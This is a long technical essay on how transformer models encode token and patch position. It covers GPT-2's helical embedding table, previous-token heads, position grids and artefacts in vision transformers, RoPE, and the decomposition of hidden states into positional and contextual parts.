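Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, plotted the cosine similarities of the fixed encoding beside those of three trained tables. Two of the tables came from BERT and RoBERTa, which have access to the whole text and learn to fill in masked words. The third came from GPT-2, which learns to predict the next token. Wang and Chen used only the first 512 positions of GPT-2's table to match the others.

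GPT-2's heatmap had a clear periodic pattern, like the fixed encoding's. BERT's heatmap showed similarity between nearby positions but no intelligible pattern at longer distances, and it had a visible break at position 128. BERT's developers had trained it first on texts of 128 tokens and then on texts of 512, and what the model learned about the early positions evidently didn't carry over in full to the later ones. RoBERTa's heatmap resembled BERT's, with some additional non-periodic structure close to the diagonal.

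Wang and Chen then tried to recover the positions from the vectors. They fitted a linear regression to predict the position number, and a logistic regression to predict which of two positions comes first.

| Position vectors | Mean error in position | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Fixed encoding | 0.0 | 5.08% |

These errors partly measure how smooth each table is. Each linear regression was fit to about 410 positions, fewer than the vectors' 768 coordinates, so it could predict the remaining positions only if they followed the same simple trend. BERT's result therefore does not prove that its vectors lack position information.

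Wang and Chen say the training task is one of the main reasons for the difference. A model that can use words on both sides of a gap may need only rough information about which ones are near, whereas GPT-2 has to rely on the preceding text. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in their data and training settings. When Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with a smaller batch size, its heatmap looked like BERT's without the break, which suggests that batch size matters too. Later work also makes the contrast less sharp. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023), in *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position*, found that some models trained to fill in masked words do, to some extent, learn wave-like position vectors.

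### The helix behind the stripes

Lukas Finnveden noticed that the cosine similarity between rows of GPT-2's position embedding table rises and falls with distance. Adam Yedidia (2023) later identified the shape that produces this periodic pattern, in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*. Yedidia applied PCA to the smallest GPT-2's table and found that three dimensions account for about 90% of the variance. In those dimensions, the positions lie in order along a helix.

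A perfect helix makes it easy to see where the stripes come from. Number the positions from the middle of the table, so that i runs from about -512 to 512, and place position i at (r cos ωi, r sin ωi, ci). The inner product of positions i and j is

r² cos(ω(i - j)) + c²ij.

The first term depends only on distance and peaks once per turn, which gives a band with stripes on either side. The second term, which comes from the steady climb along the axis, is positive when both positions lie in the same half of the table and negative otherwise. It adds two faint blocks, so the matrix is no longer exactly Toeplitz. The climb helps the model distinguish positions a full turn apart, which would have the same vector on a plain circle.

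Yedidia compared nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford researchers. All had a clear helix except GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest, and nobody has explained the exception. The Stanford helices were shakier and had more loops. Position 0, which normally holds a marker for the start of the text, was always an outlier, and the last position, 1,023, was also an outlier in the smallest GPT-2. In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so positions also strayed from the helix. Removing them made the helix cleaner and raised the share of variance that three dimensions explained.

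GPT-2's learned table uses far fewer frequencies than the fixed encoding. The fixed encoding gives equal weight to 384 frequencies, with periods from 6.28 to about 61,000 positions. About 115 of them repeat in fewer than 100 positions, so no three directions could hold 90% of the encoding's variance. GPT-2's table has one dominant frequency, a slow drift and a small remainder, which is why its side stripes are stronger.

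The frequencies a model learns seem to depend on details of its training. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, plotted the same heatmap for several other families of models with learned position embeddings. Among the OPT models, which Meta trained on general text, only the 350-million-parameter version had GPT-2's regular stripes. Of the three Galactica models they plotted, which were trained on academic papers, the two smaller ones had stripes, but the 6.7-billion-parameter one came closer to a simple decline with distance. Two models with GPT-2's design but trained on Python code had patterns of their own. The stripes fell at different distances in different models, so they are unlikely to reflect a structure in language such as sentence length. Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillations help the model or are a by-product of training.

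Yedidia could not explain why training produces a helix either. One explanation suggested by readers of the post is layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard length before it enters a module. Rescaling would remove most of the differences between position vectors on a straight line through the origin, but it would preserve the differences between vectors on a curve that stays at a roughly constant distance from the origin. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

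### How attention heads find the preceding token

The heatmap doesn't show how the model uses the helix. In August 2023, Yedidia studied this through previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one. The model relies on these heads to continue a phrase that occurred earlier in the text. A later head attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, which it can do only if a previous-token head has already recorded what that predecessor was.

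The obvious mechanism would be for the head to match the current position with the vector of the position before it. An experiment on the smallest GPT-2 counts against this. Yedidia averaged the rows of the position table in groups of ten, so that ten successive positions shared one vector. The model's output hardly changed, and it still repeated two words in the right order with over 99% confidence. Performance broke down only with groups of about 50 to 100. The exact order of neighbouring tokens must therefore come from somewhere else, and the remaining source is the mask that stops a head from attending to later tokens. Yedidia's account has five steps:

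1. Some heads in the first layers spread their attention roughly evenly over all preceding tokens. The mask makes this set larger at each position, so their outputs add a further position signal to the residual stream. It also forms a helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original but along a different curve.
2. A previous-token head in layer 2 or 3 compares this signal with a direction tangent to the helix at the current position. Near that position, later tokens receive higher scores than earlier ones.
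3. The mask removes all tokens after the current one, which leaves the current token with the highest score.
4. The head gives a low score to tokens whose vectors match the current token's own. This rules out the current token, and the one before it wins.
5. A head in layer 4 combines the rough results of several such heads and attends almost exclusively to the preceding token.

The tangent in step 2 matters because neighbouring positions on a slow curve are barely separated. Suppose the curve is a circle with one turn every 500 positions (ω = 2π/500). A head that aims at position t gives position i the score cos(ω(i - t)), so the positions on either side of t score only 0.00008 less than t. With the tangent, the score is sin(ω(i - t)), which changes by 0.0126 per step near t, about 160 times as much. Other information in the residual stream could easily swamp the smaller difference, but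 is less likely to swamp the larger one.

Interventions support parts of this account. When Yedidia prevented every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers, the attention pattern of the layer-4 head broke down at those tokens. Averaging the later position signal in groups of ten severely damaged a layer-2 head but barely affected the layer-4 head, as expected if the layer-4 head uses results that the earlier heads have already computed. Yedidia also had the model copy the phrase "ninja turtle pirate". Redirecting the layer-4 head and doubling its output changed the predicted word after "ninja" from "turtle" (99%) to "pirate" (65%). Redirecting the head without doubling its output had little effect, so other heads probably carry the same information.

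The tangent and the low score for matching tokens have weaker support. Yedidia inferred both from the attention scores, which rise towards later positions, with a dark diagonal, and did not test either by changing it alone. The evidence also comes from one small model and a handful of prompts. Still, it is a useful warning against reading a mechanism from a heatmap. These heads seem to find neighbours using a slope along the curve together with the mask, although the bright band suggests that they use similarity, which is the same on both sides of the diagonal.

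### Later studies, and models without a table

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, looked for the helix in GPT-2's hidden states. They ran 128 book passages of 1,024 tokens through the model, averaged the hidden states at each position over the passages and the middle layers, and scaled vectors to unit length. They then reduced the data to six dimensions with PCA and plotted all 15 pairs of dimensions. Every plot had a clear pattern along the sequence, so the curve extends well beyond the three dimensions in which Yedidia drew it. The paper lists the model as GPT-2 Large but numbers its layers from 0 to 11, which fits the smallest version, so it is unclear which model they used.

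Ning and colleagues repeated the analysis on LLaMa-7B, which has no position table. The early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones, and the pattern disappeared after the first few dimensions. They could not tell whether the position encoding produced this shape or whether attention outputs become more alike as the number of preceding tokens grows. Only the first explanation would make the shape a position code like GPT-2's table.

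LLaMa uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), as do the Qwen and DeepSeek models that Luo and Love cite as the current standard. Each attention head splits its query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so nothing is added to the token vectors. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their inner product unchanged, so the score for a query at position i and a key at position j depends on position only through i - j. If the query and the key are identical before rotation, the score is a weighted sum of cosines of i - j, much like the inner product of the fixed encoding, so the Toeplitz structure appears in the attention scores rather than in the token vectors.

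A reader of Yedidia's first post overlooked this change and plotted what seemed to be the position embeddings of Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M. Unlike GPT-2's, they appeared to use all their dimensions. Another reader pointed out that both models use rotary encoding and have no table of position embeddings, so the plot probably showed the fixed rotations. In such models, a similarity matrix could reveal a position code only in the hidden states.

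## Vision transformers: the image grid recovered from a list of patches

Vision transformers process images instead of text, and many of them store a table of position vectors like GPT-2's. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. The model cuts the image into square patches, which form a two-dimensional grid, but it receives them as a list. If the patches are 32 pixels wide, for example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives seven rows of seven patches, which are read row by row into a list of 49. The model multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a token vector, then adds the learned position vector for that place in the list. An extra token at the front collects the information for classifying the image.

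This design does not specify that patch 8 lies directly below patch 1. As with GPT-2's table, any structure in the vectors must come from training, here on images whose neighbouring patches tend to look alike.

### Forty-nine small heatmaps

Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted the similarities between position vectors in ViT-L/32, which has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and patches 32 pixels wide. Their figure is a seven-by-seven grid of tiles, one for each patch, and each tile is a seven-by-seven heatmap. The tile in row 3, column 5 shows the cosine similarity between the position vector of the patch at that location and the position vectors of all the patches, with each value drawn at its patch's place in the image. Patches close together had similar vectors, and so did patches in the same row or column.

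The tiles contain the same 49 × 49 = 2,401 numbers as the ordinary similarity matrix. Each tile is one line of the matrix, folded into rows. The 3-by-3 grid from the earlier section on heatmap patterns is small enough to show this. Line 5 of its matrix, for the patch in the centre, reads 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0. Folding it after every third number gives a cross:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
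|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In ViT-L/32, the tile for row 3, column 5 is line 19 of the flattened matrix. The horizontal arm of the tile's cross is entries 15 to 21 of that line, which are part of a filled square on the main diagonal. The vertical arm is entries 5, 12, 19, 26 and so on, which lie on stripes seven steps apart.

Tiles are easier to read, but the analyst has to know the width of the grid to fold the lines correctly. With the wrong width, the vertical arm becomes a slanted line. The analyst can plot the flattened matrix without knowing the width, then read the width from the spacing of the stripes. Folding alone cannot create a cross. If the vectors encoded only the order of the list, the vertical arm would be missing, and the tile for the last patch of row 3 would also be bright at the first patch of row 4, on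 the opposite side of the image.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the exact similarity pattern depended on the training settings, and larger grids sometimes had a wave-like structure as well.

### Whether the grid affects accuracy

The same paper compares four ways of giving position information to ViT-B/16, a smaller model with 14 rows of 14 patches. The one-dimensional version is the standard table. The two-dimensional version joins a row vector and a column vector, each half the usual length, end to end, which builds a row-and-column pattern into the similarities. The relative version adds to each attention score a learned term that depends on how far apart the two patches are in the list. The accuracies come from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with a linear classifier fitted to the frozen model's outputs for five images per class.

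| Position information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| One-dimensional | 64.2% |
| Two-dimensional | 64.0% |
| Relative | 64.0% |

Position information raised accuracy by almost three points, but its form hardly mattered. Adding the one-dimensional vectors at every layer instead of only at the input changed accuracy by 0.24 points, about as much as the gap between the one- and two-dimensional versions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that the model learns the grid anyway, so supplying it brings no benefit. They also suggest that a 14 by 14 grid is small enough for any of these methods to learn easily.

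This comparison doesn't establish that the similarities between position vectors are useful, because it didn't include a model with 196 unrelated vectors, which could still identify every patch. The comparison is also weak evidence of how far a trained model relies on position, since a model that never had position information can learn to manage without it.

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) tested that reliance directly in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states entering the third layer of four models with learned position vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In the main model, only 20 of the 3,840 directions were needed to describe the grid, and nearly all of them responded to a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns.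 Removing the row directions made a probe much less accurate at reading the row, while the column remained easy to read. Removing the column directions had the opposite effect. The hidden states thus contain roughly the code assumed in the 3-by-3 example, a row part plus a column part.

The next experiment swapped these components between patches. Swapping them with the same patch of another image, which leaves the encoded position correct, lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Swapping them between patches of the same image, which scrambles the position, lowered it by 24 to 31 points more in the three models tested. In one example, the model's classification changed from coffee pot to water jug although the pixels were unchanged. The loss is far larger than three points because these models had learned to use position and were given false information about it. The row-and-column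 code therefore matters to a model that has it, even though a model trained without position does nearly as well on this kind of task.

### Position artefacts in the output

Many applications use a vision transformer's final hidden states, one per patch, to outline objects or match parts of two images. Position information in these vectors can interfere with such uses. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found grid-like artefacts in the vectors that were unrelated to the image's content. The artefacts also spoiled similarity maps, each of which compares one patch with all the others and so corresponds to a single tile of the figure above.

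Yang and colleagues traced the artefacts to the position vectors with three tests on DINOv2, a model that Meta trained without labels. Feeding the model zeros instead of an image produced much the same artefacts. A version trained without position vectors produced none. In a video, the artefacts stayed in roughly the same place while the scene changed. The artefacts also appeared in small models, so they differ from the few outlier tokens with very long vectors that other researchers had described in large models.

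To separate position from content, Yang and colleagues wrote the output as a sum of three terms:

output ≈ f(image) + g(position) + h(image, position).

A single pass through the model cannot separate the terms, so they took 768 random crops of each image, resized them and flipped some. A dog's ear, for example, then appears at a different grid position in each crop. They fitted f as a function of the location in the original image, so that the ear has the same value in every crop, and g as a table with one vector per grid position, shared by all the crops. Halfway through the fitting, they froze g and added a small network for h, with a penalty to keep its contribution small. The fitting takes 100 seconds or more per image, so they trained one extra transformer layer on 10,000 cleaned examples. This layer removes the artefacts from new images in a single pass.

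The cleaned vectors depended less on position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between DINOv2's output and the patch coordinates fell from 0.44 to 0.22, and for DeiT-III, a model trained on image labels, it fell from 0.34 to 0.06. Performance on several tasks improved:

| Task and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, DINOv2 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Segmentation, DINO | 63.0 | 66.2 |
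| Object discovery without labels, DINOv2 | 30.8 | 58.0 |
| Depth estimation, DeiT-III | 72.2 | 71.4 |

The last row shows that the gains were not universal. They also don't come entirely from removing position. In a separate segmentation test, combining the crops without a position term raised DINOv2's score from 65.4 to 67.8, and including the term raised it to 70.8. Combining many views of the same image therefore accounted for a little under half of that improvement.

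Object detection, which requires the coordinates of a box around each object, did not improve at first. Yang and colleagues suspected that they had removed information the task needs. After they added a fixed position encoding back to the cleaned vectors, scores rose by 0.5 to 1.2 points. *ElasticDino* (2026) similarly warns that removing position entirely makes it much harder to model spatial relations between objects.

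### Telling position from image content

Adjacent patches of a photograph often show the same wall or stretch of sky. The similarity matrix of one image can therefore have a grid pattern even if the model has no position information. Averaging the activations at each position over many images removes most of the content, as it does for texts, but photographs tend to have sky at the top and the main subject near the middle, and this layout remains in the averages.

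One solution is to use images without a layout. Yang and colleagues used zeros, and *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) used microscope images of uniform materials, photographs of textures, and white noise. But such inputs differ from the training data, and Pawlowsky and colleagues found that position tends to stand out more when the images are unfamiliar. The results may therefore overstate the influence of position in ordinary photographs.

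Mannes and colleagues instead kept ordinary photographs and shuffled the patch contents, leaving the position signal at each place unchanged. Any remaining similarity between neighbours must then come from position. They summarised the similarity matrix as a rank correlation between the similarity of two patches and their closeness on the grid. As a check, they also removed the position signal, and the correlation fell below 0.03 in every layer. The correlation makes layers easy to compare, but it would not distinguish a cross-shaped pattern of similarity from a round one.

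We can also compute a cross-similarity matrix between two unrelated images, which works for the same reason as with two unrelated texts. If the top-left patches of a street scene and a bowl of fruit match each other best, shared content is unlikely to be the reason.

### Current encoders and rotary position encoding

Newer vision models often use RoPE, with angles that depend on the patch's row and column. RoPE adds nothing to the token vectors, so Pawlowsky and colleagues tested whether the output still contains position by training a linear probe to predict each patch's coordinates from its final hidden state. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²), where 1 is a perfect prediction and a value below zero is worse than guessing the average.

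| Model | Position encoding | Training | Microscope images | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | RoPE | no labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 (base) | learned | no labels | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| SAM | learned | no labels, then segmentation | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| CLIP | learned | image captions | 0.12 | -0.06 |
| EVA02 | RoPE | imitation of CLIP | 0.09 | -0.10 |
| Standard ViT | learned | image labels | 0.07 | -0.05 |

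The two RoPE models are at opposite ends of the range, so the type of encoding does not determine the score. Training without labels seems to matter more, although nobody has explained why. SAM is harder to classify because its second stage of training used labels. Its high score could be left over from the first stage, or it could come from training on segmentation, which requires an answer for every part of the image.

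These scores seem to contradict Yang and colleagues, who saw clear artefacts in CLIP and EVA02 but few in the original DINO, which scores 0.66 to 0.71 on the microscope images. The two studies probably measured different patterns. A linear probe for coordinates detects smooth gradients across the image that are hard to see, but misses obvious ones such as fine repeating textures. This would explain why Yang and colleagues' cleaning method lowered the probe's score for the small DINOv2 only from 0.86 to 0.80. A low score also doesn't mean that the model never encoded position, since Mannes and colleagues could read a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time near the input of a supervised model.

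In DINOv3, the gradients cause false matches between images. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) compared an object in one image with every patch of another. They found spurious similarity at the coordinates the object had in the first image, especially where the second image had only a plain background. To remove it, they ran an image of random noise through DINOv3 once, found the few directions in which the output vectors were largest overall, and removed those directions from the vectors of real images. This improved the matching of corresponding points between images by up to 6.6 percentage points. For grouping patches within one image, they kept the original vectors because position helps there. They saw a much weaker bias in DINOv2. They suspect that the stronger bias in DINOv3 comes from a part of its training that keeps the statistics of its patch vectors stable,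 but they did not test this.

RoPE gives attention heads only the offset between two patches, but Mannes and colleagues found that models can recover absolute coordinates by using the edges of the image as reference points. In four RoPE models, probes on the hidden states entering the fifth layer identified the row or column of border patches with 95 to 100% accuracy, compared with 14 to 56% for interior patches. Unlike in models with a position table, the similarity between neighbours starts at zero and grows over the first few layers. With the rotations switched off in the first six of twelve layers, the later layers restored 50 to 71% of this similarity, whereas models with a position table never recovered it after their position directions were removed.

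Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced DINOv2's position vectors with a penalty on attention between distant patches. They measured distance as if opposite sides of the image were joined, so that the image had no edges, and retrained the model to reproduce its old outputs. The probe's score on microscope images fell from 0.86 to -0.06, and similarity maps of a battery electrode became far more even. On three standard segmentation benchmarks the new model did about as well as the original. It was worse at keeping large objects together in high-resolution images, where its output followed local colour and texture more closely.

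## The average hidden state at each position in language models

GPT-2's position table contains only the position information that enters the first layer. Studying position in later layers requires separating it from the content of the text. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) does this by averaging the hidden states at each position, in every layer of GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2.

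### Splitting a hidden state into four parts

Suppose we run C texts of T tokens each through a model and pick one layer. Let h(c, t) be the hidden state at position t of text c. Song and Zhong write it as a sum of four vectors:

h(c, t) = µ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t).

Here µ is the mean of all C × T hidden states. The positional part, pos(t), is the centred positional average, which is the mean over all texts at position t, minus µ. The text part, ctx(c), is the mean over all positions of text c, minus µ. The remainder is what the other three terms do not account for, such as the effect of a particular word at a particular position. Statisticians call this split two-way analysis of variance.

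Two texts of three tokens, with hidden states of two numbers each, are enough to show the calculation:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (2, 4) | (6, 2) | (7, 3) | (5, 3) |
| Text B | (2, -2) | (6, 0) | (7, -1) | (5, -1) |
| Mean | (2, 1) | (6, 1) | (7, 1) | (5, 1) |

The overall mean is (5, 1). Subtracting it from the bottom row gives the positional parts (-3, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and subtracting it from the last column gives the text parts (0, 2) and (0, -2). For position 1 of text A, the overall mean, positional part and text part add up to (2, 3). The actual hidden state is (2, 4), so the remainder is (0, 1). The raw averages for positions 1 and 3 have similarity 0.95, but after centring they point in opposite directions.

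The positional parts always add up to zero, and so do the text parts, but the procedure does not guarantee that the positional parts are perpendicular to the text parts. They are perpendicular in the example only because position changes the first coordinate and the text changes the second. If they are also perpendicular in a real model, that is a property of the model and not a result of the procedure.

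Song and Zhong averaged the hidden state at each position over 6,400 texts, which shrinks the contribution of unrelated words by a factor of 80. Averaging also suppresses the misleading band caused by attention heads that average over overlapping sets of tokens. An effect of the number of preceding tokens would remain, because it is the same in every text.

### One matrix with three regions

For GPT-2, Song and Zhong put 128 positional parts and 128 text parts into a single list, scaled them all to length one and computed the Gram matrix. The text parts came from four documents, with 32 samples from each, sorted by document. The resulting 256-by-256 heatmap has three kinds of region:

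| | Positions | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | smooth, without breaks | close to 0 |
| Texts | close to 0 | bright squares, one per document |

The squares show that samples from the same document have similar text parts. The near-zero regions show that position and topic occupy almost perpendicular directions. An attention head can use this separation. Its score for two tokens is a product of their hidden states with a learned matrix in between, so splitting each hidden state into a positional part and a text part gives four terms. Two terms combine position with text, and they stay small if the learned matrix also avoids mixing the two sets of directions. Song and Zhong found that most heads have weights roughly like this, with a low-rank part aligned with the positional averages.

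They also use the smooth region to explain why so many heads attend to nearby tokens. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the purely positional term is highest at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. If that term also changes smoothly, the tokens just before it must score almost as high. This can explain attention to a group of nearby tokens, but not the previous-token heads that Yedidia studied, which attend to exactly one token.

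In a PCA plot, GPT-2's average hidden states at each position form a spiral in successive layers. The average length of the hidden states grows more than a hundredfold across layers, and the hidden states at layers 0 and 1 are nearly perpendicular, so the spiral is not simply the position embedding table's helix passed along the residual stream. In the last few layers, the spiral may collapse into fewer dimensions.

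### The size of the positional part

Song and Zhong repeated the measurements on several collections of text. The table gives the range for each model, averaged over layers.

| Model | Estimated rank | Relative size | Similarity, same cluster | Similarity, different clusters | Position–text overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4–11.7 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.41–0.44 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BERT | 12.5–12.6 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.26–0.31 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.04–0.05 |
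| BLOOM | 10.0–10.2 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.31–0.32 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 8.7–9.4 | 0.07–0.21 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.17–0.47 | 0.19–0.32 |

The estimated rank is the number of dimensions that the positional averages occupy. It differs little between models, but the relative size differs a lot. The relative size compares the positional parts with the full centred hidden states, each measured along the direction in which it is strongest, so a value of 0.84 does not mean that position makes up 84% of the hidden state. In the two-text example above, the relative size is 1, although position accounts for only half of the total squared length.

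The positional part is smaller in Llama 2 than in GPT-2, which matches a change in how the models encode position. GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to every token, whereas BLOOM lowers attention scores with distance and Llama 2 uses RoPE. The four models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't prove that the encoding is responsible, but one would expect a smaller positional part when nothing adds position directly to the residual stream.

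A heatmap of positional averages hides this difference because it scales every vector to length one, so the band for Llama 2 can look as vivid as the band for GPT-2. The difference has a large effect in a heatmap of a single text. Suppose the positional part of each hidden state is 0.84 times as long as the whole centred state and perpendicular to the rest. If two tokens have identical positional parts, position then contributes 0.84² = 0.71 to their cosine similarity. At 0.14, Llama 2's value on ordinary web text, it contributes 0.02. This calculation is rough because it treats relative size as a ratio of lengths, but a band that stands out in one text from a model like Llama 2 probably comes from the words rather than their positions.

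Estimating a small positional part also requires averaging over more texts. When its relative size is 0.07, averaging over 100 texts leaves so much word content that two identical positional parts appear to have a similarity of only 0.33. Averaging over 6,400 texts raises this to 0.97. When the relative size is 0.84, 100 texts are plenty.

The other two regions are also less clear in Llama 2. Random directions would give a position–text overlap of about 0.1. Llama 2's overlap is higher on every dataset, though it varies widely between layers. On Wikipedia text, its similarity is 0.60 within clusters and 0.47 between them, so the squares would hardly stand out.

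### Measurements on newer models

Few studies report the relative size of the positional part in models newer than Llama 2. The closest recent studies measure position in other ways.

Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained small six-layer models on the same data with the same settings, changing only how they represent position. These models fill in masked words using the whole text. A linear probe predicted each token's position in documents of 512 tokens. The table gives the share of variance in position that the probe explained (R²).

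| Position encoding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Learned bias on attention scores | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In the last layer, the score fell to 0.06 for RoPE and to 0.24 or 0.34 for the learned table (the paper gives both figures). Lequeu and colleagues traced at least part of this drop to the training task, which uses the last hidden state to predict words. In a version of the model with a separate stream for position, the score dropped this way only when the word predictions also used that stream. A heatmap of the last layer can therefore fail to show a position code that was present one layer earlier.

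These results support the idea that RoPE leaves little position information in the hidden states, but they may understate how much there is in models that predict the next token. In vision transformers with RoPE, Mannes and colleagues found that the rotations are the only source of position information, and that probe accuracy falls to chance when all the rotations are switched off. Next-token models also get position information from the causal mask.

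Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for effects of position on the attention scores of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models. They first fitted one free value for each distance between two tokens, which would be enough if position came only from RoPE. Adding the two tokens' positions as predictors improved R² by 0.25 to 0.31 for the first five tokens of a text, but by less than 0.02 after the first 25. In such models, we should expect the clearest positional structure in the top-left corner of a heatmap, although attention scores are only indirect evidence about hidden states.

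The position signal they found spanned more than one direction. In a small Llama model, removing the direction that best predicts position reduced the effect by 3%, while switching off 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17%. This fits with Song and Zhong's rank estimates, since a curve in nine dimensions would remain if one were removed.

The first token needs separate treatment. It can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is identical in every text that begins with the same marker. In the Llama and Mistral models that Ruscio and colleagues measured, this hidden state was also about 14 times as long as a typical one. Suppose 127 other positions have hidden states of length 1, with mutually perpendicular positional parts of length 0.14. Including the first token shifts the overall mean by 14/128 = 0.11, and centring then gives all the other positions a shared component of that length.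 The similarity between their positional parts rises from 0 to about 0.38 without any change in the model. Song and Zhong sensibly left the first token out.

Single coordinates can cause a similar distortion. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) divides each coordinate of the hidden states by its standard deviation before applying a similar decomposition, because a few "rogue dimensions" with very large values would otherwise dominate. This scaling changes the angles between vectors, so an author who uses it should mention it beside the heatmap.

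### Why a smooth matrix needs only a few slow waves

Song and Zhong prove a theorem that connects the smooth region of the heatmap to the spiral. Let G be the Gram matrix of T positional parts, all of length one. To avoid artificial jumps at the edges, they first extend G with its mirror images to a matrix G̃ with 2T rows and columns, which can repeat without a break. They then measure how abruptly the entries change by taking differences in both directions at once. For two neighbouring entries a and b in one row, and the entries c and d directly below them, they compute

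T² (a - b - c + d).

This operation can be applied m times in a row. Let D be the largest entry, ignoring signs, after m rounds. The theorem states that for every k up to T, some matrix G*, built from only k slow cosine waves, satisfies

(1/T) ‖G - G*‖ ≤ 6D / (8k)ᵐ,

where the double bars stand for the largest singular value. If D is moderate, doubling the number of waves divides the bound by 2ᵐ, so a few waves reproduce a very smooth matrix almost perfectly.

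The idea behind this is that taking differences amplifies fast waves more than slow ones:

1. Any repeating matrix is a sum of waves, each with one frequency s down the rows and another, s′, along the columns.
2. Subtracting the previous entry and multiplying by T scales a wave of frequency s by 2T sin(πs/2T), which is at least 2s. After m rounds in both directions, the wave has grown by a factor of at least (4ss′)ᵐ.
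3. No entry is larger than D after those m rounds, so no wave can be much larger than D either. Before the differences, its size was therefore at most about D/(4ss′)ᵐ, which is tiny for fast waves.
4. Differences wipe out a constant, so this argument doesn't cover frequency zero. Here centring helps, because positional parts that add up to zero leave no constant component in G.

The remaining matrix has rank at most k, so the positional parts must lie close to a smooth curve in at most k dimensions.

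The theorem uses "smooth" in a strict sense. The earlier section on heatmap patterns described a narrow band produced by three active coordinates, with similarities of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. That band is perfectly regular, but with 128 positions its first difference on the diagonal is about 10,900, compared with about 39 for points spread evenly around one large circle. The narrow band needs many frequencies, so a clean adjacency pattern does not guarantee a low-dimensional spiral.

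Song and Zhong measured smoothness in real models by writing each Gram matrix as a sum of cosine waves and adding up the squared weights of the lowest-frequency waves. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies in each direction accounted for 95.4% of the total, and the ten lowest for 99.7%. On unfamiliar input, the ten lowest accounted for 95.6% in BLOOM, which was given random tokens, 84.0% in a small transformer trained on Shakespeare, and 70.2% in BERT. Random tokens have no topics or sentences, so the smoothness in BLOOM can't come from the text.

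The theorem holds for any list of vectors and does not explain why training produces a smooth one. Training does not always produce a smooth list. Lequeu and colleagues trained a model with a learned table in which fast waves dominated the two leading components, which together held only 23.4% of the variance. The model with a separate position stream learned two slow waves that held 94.1%. Slow variation is not unique to position. According to *Towards Compressive and Scalable Recurrent Memory* (2026), Kai and colleagues found in 2025 that the keys and values in Llama-2-7B vary mostly at low frequencies along a text, especially in deeper layers.

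### The fractured matrix of a model trained on addition

Song and Zhong contrast these language models with a small transformer trained to add numbers of five to ten digits. It has four layers with four heads each and reads sums such as "12345+67890=80235" one character at a time. The Gram matrix of its positional averages is broken into many regions with sharp edges, and the ten lowest frequencies account for only about 50% of the total. The model is over 99% accurate on sums like those in training, but its average accuracy is below 20% on numbers with fewer than five digits.

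They believe that the lack of smoothness is "likely an intrinsic bottleneck" for arithmetic, and report that their results also hold with relative position encodings. If they are right, a fractured heatmap would be a sign that a model will fail on inputs of a new length. But the experiments show only that fractured heatmaps and this failure occur together, because none of them made the matrix smoother while keeping the task the same. GPT-2 is also the most extreme comparison available, since BERT's 70% is closer to the addition model's figure than to GPT-2's.

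A simpler explanation is that position in a fixed format largely determines a token's role. In the training sums, the first five characters are always digits of the first number, and a plus sign never appears before position 6. Averaging over thousands of sums removes the effect of the particular digits but not of these roles. In prose, a verb or a full stop can appear almost anywhere, so averaging removes the effect of roles too. The positional averages of the addition model could therefore have sharp edges even if the model also contained a smooth position code.

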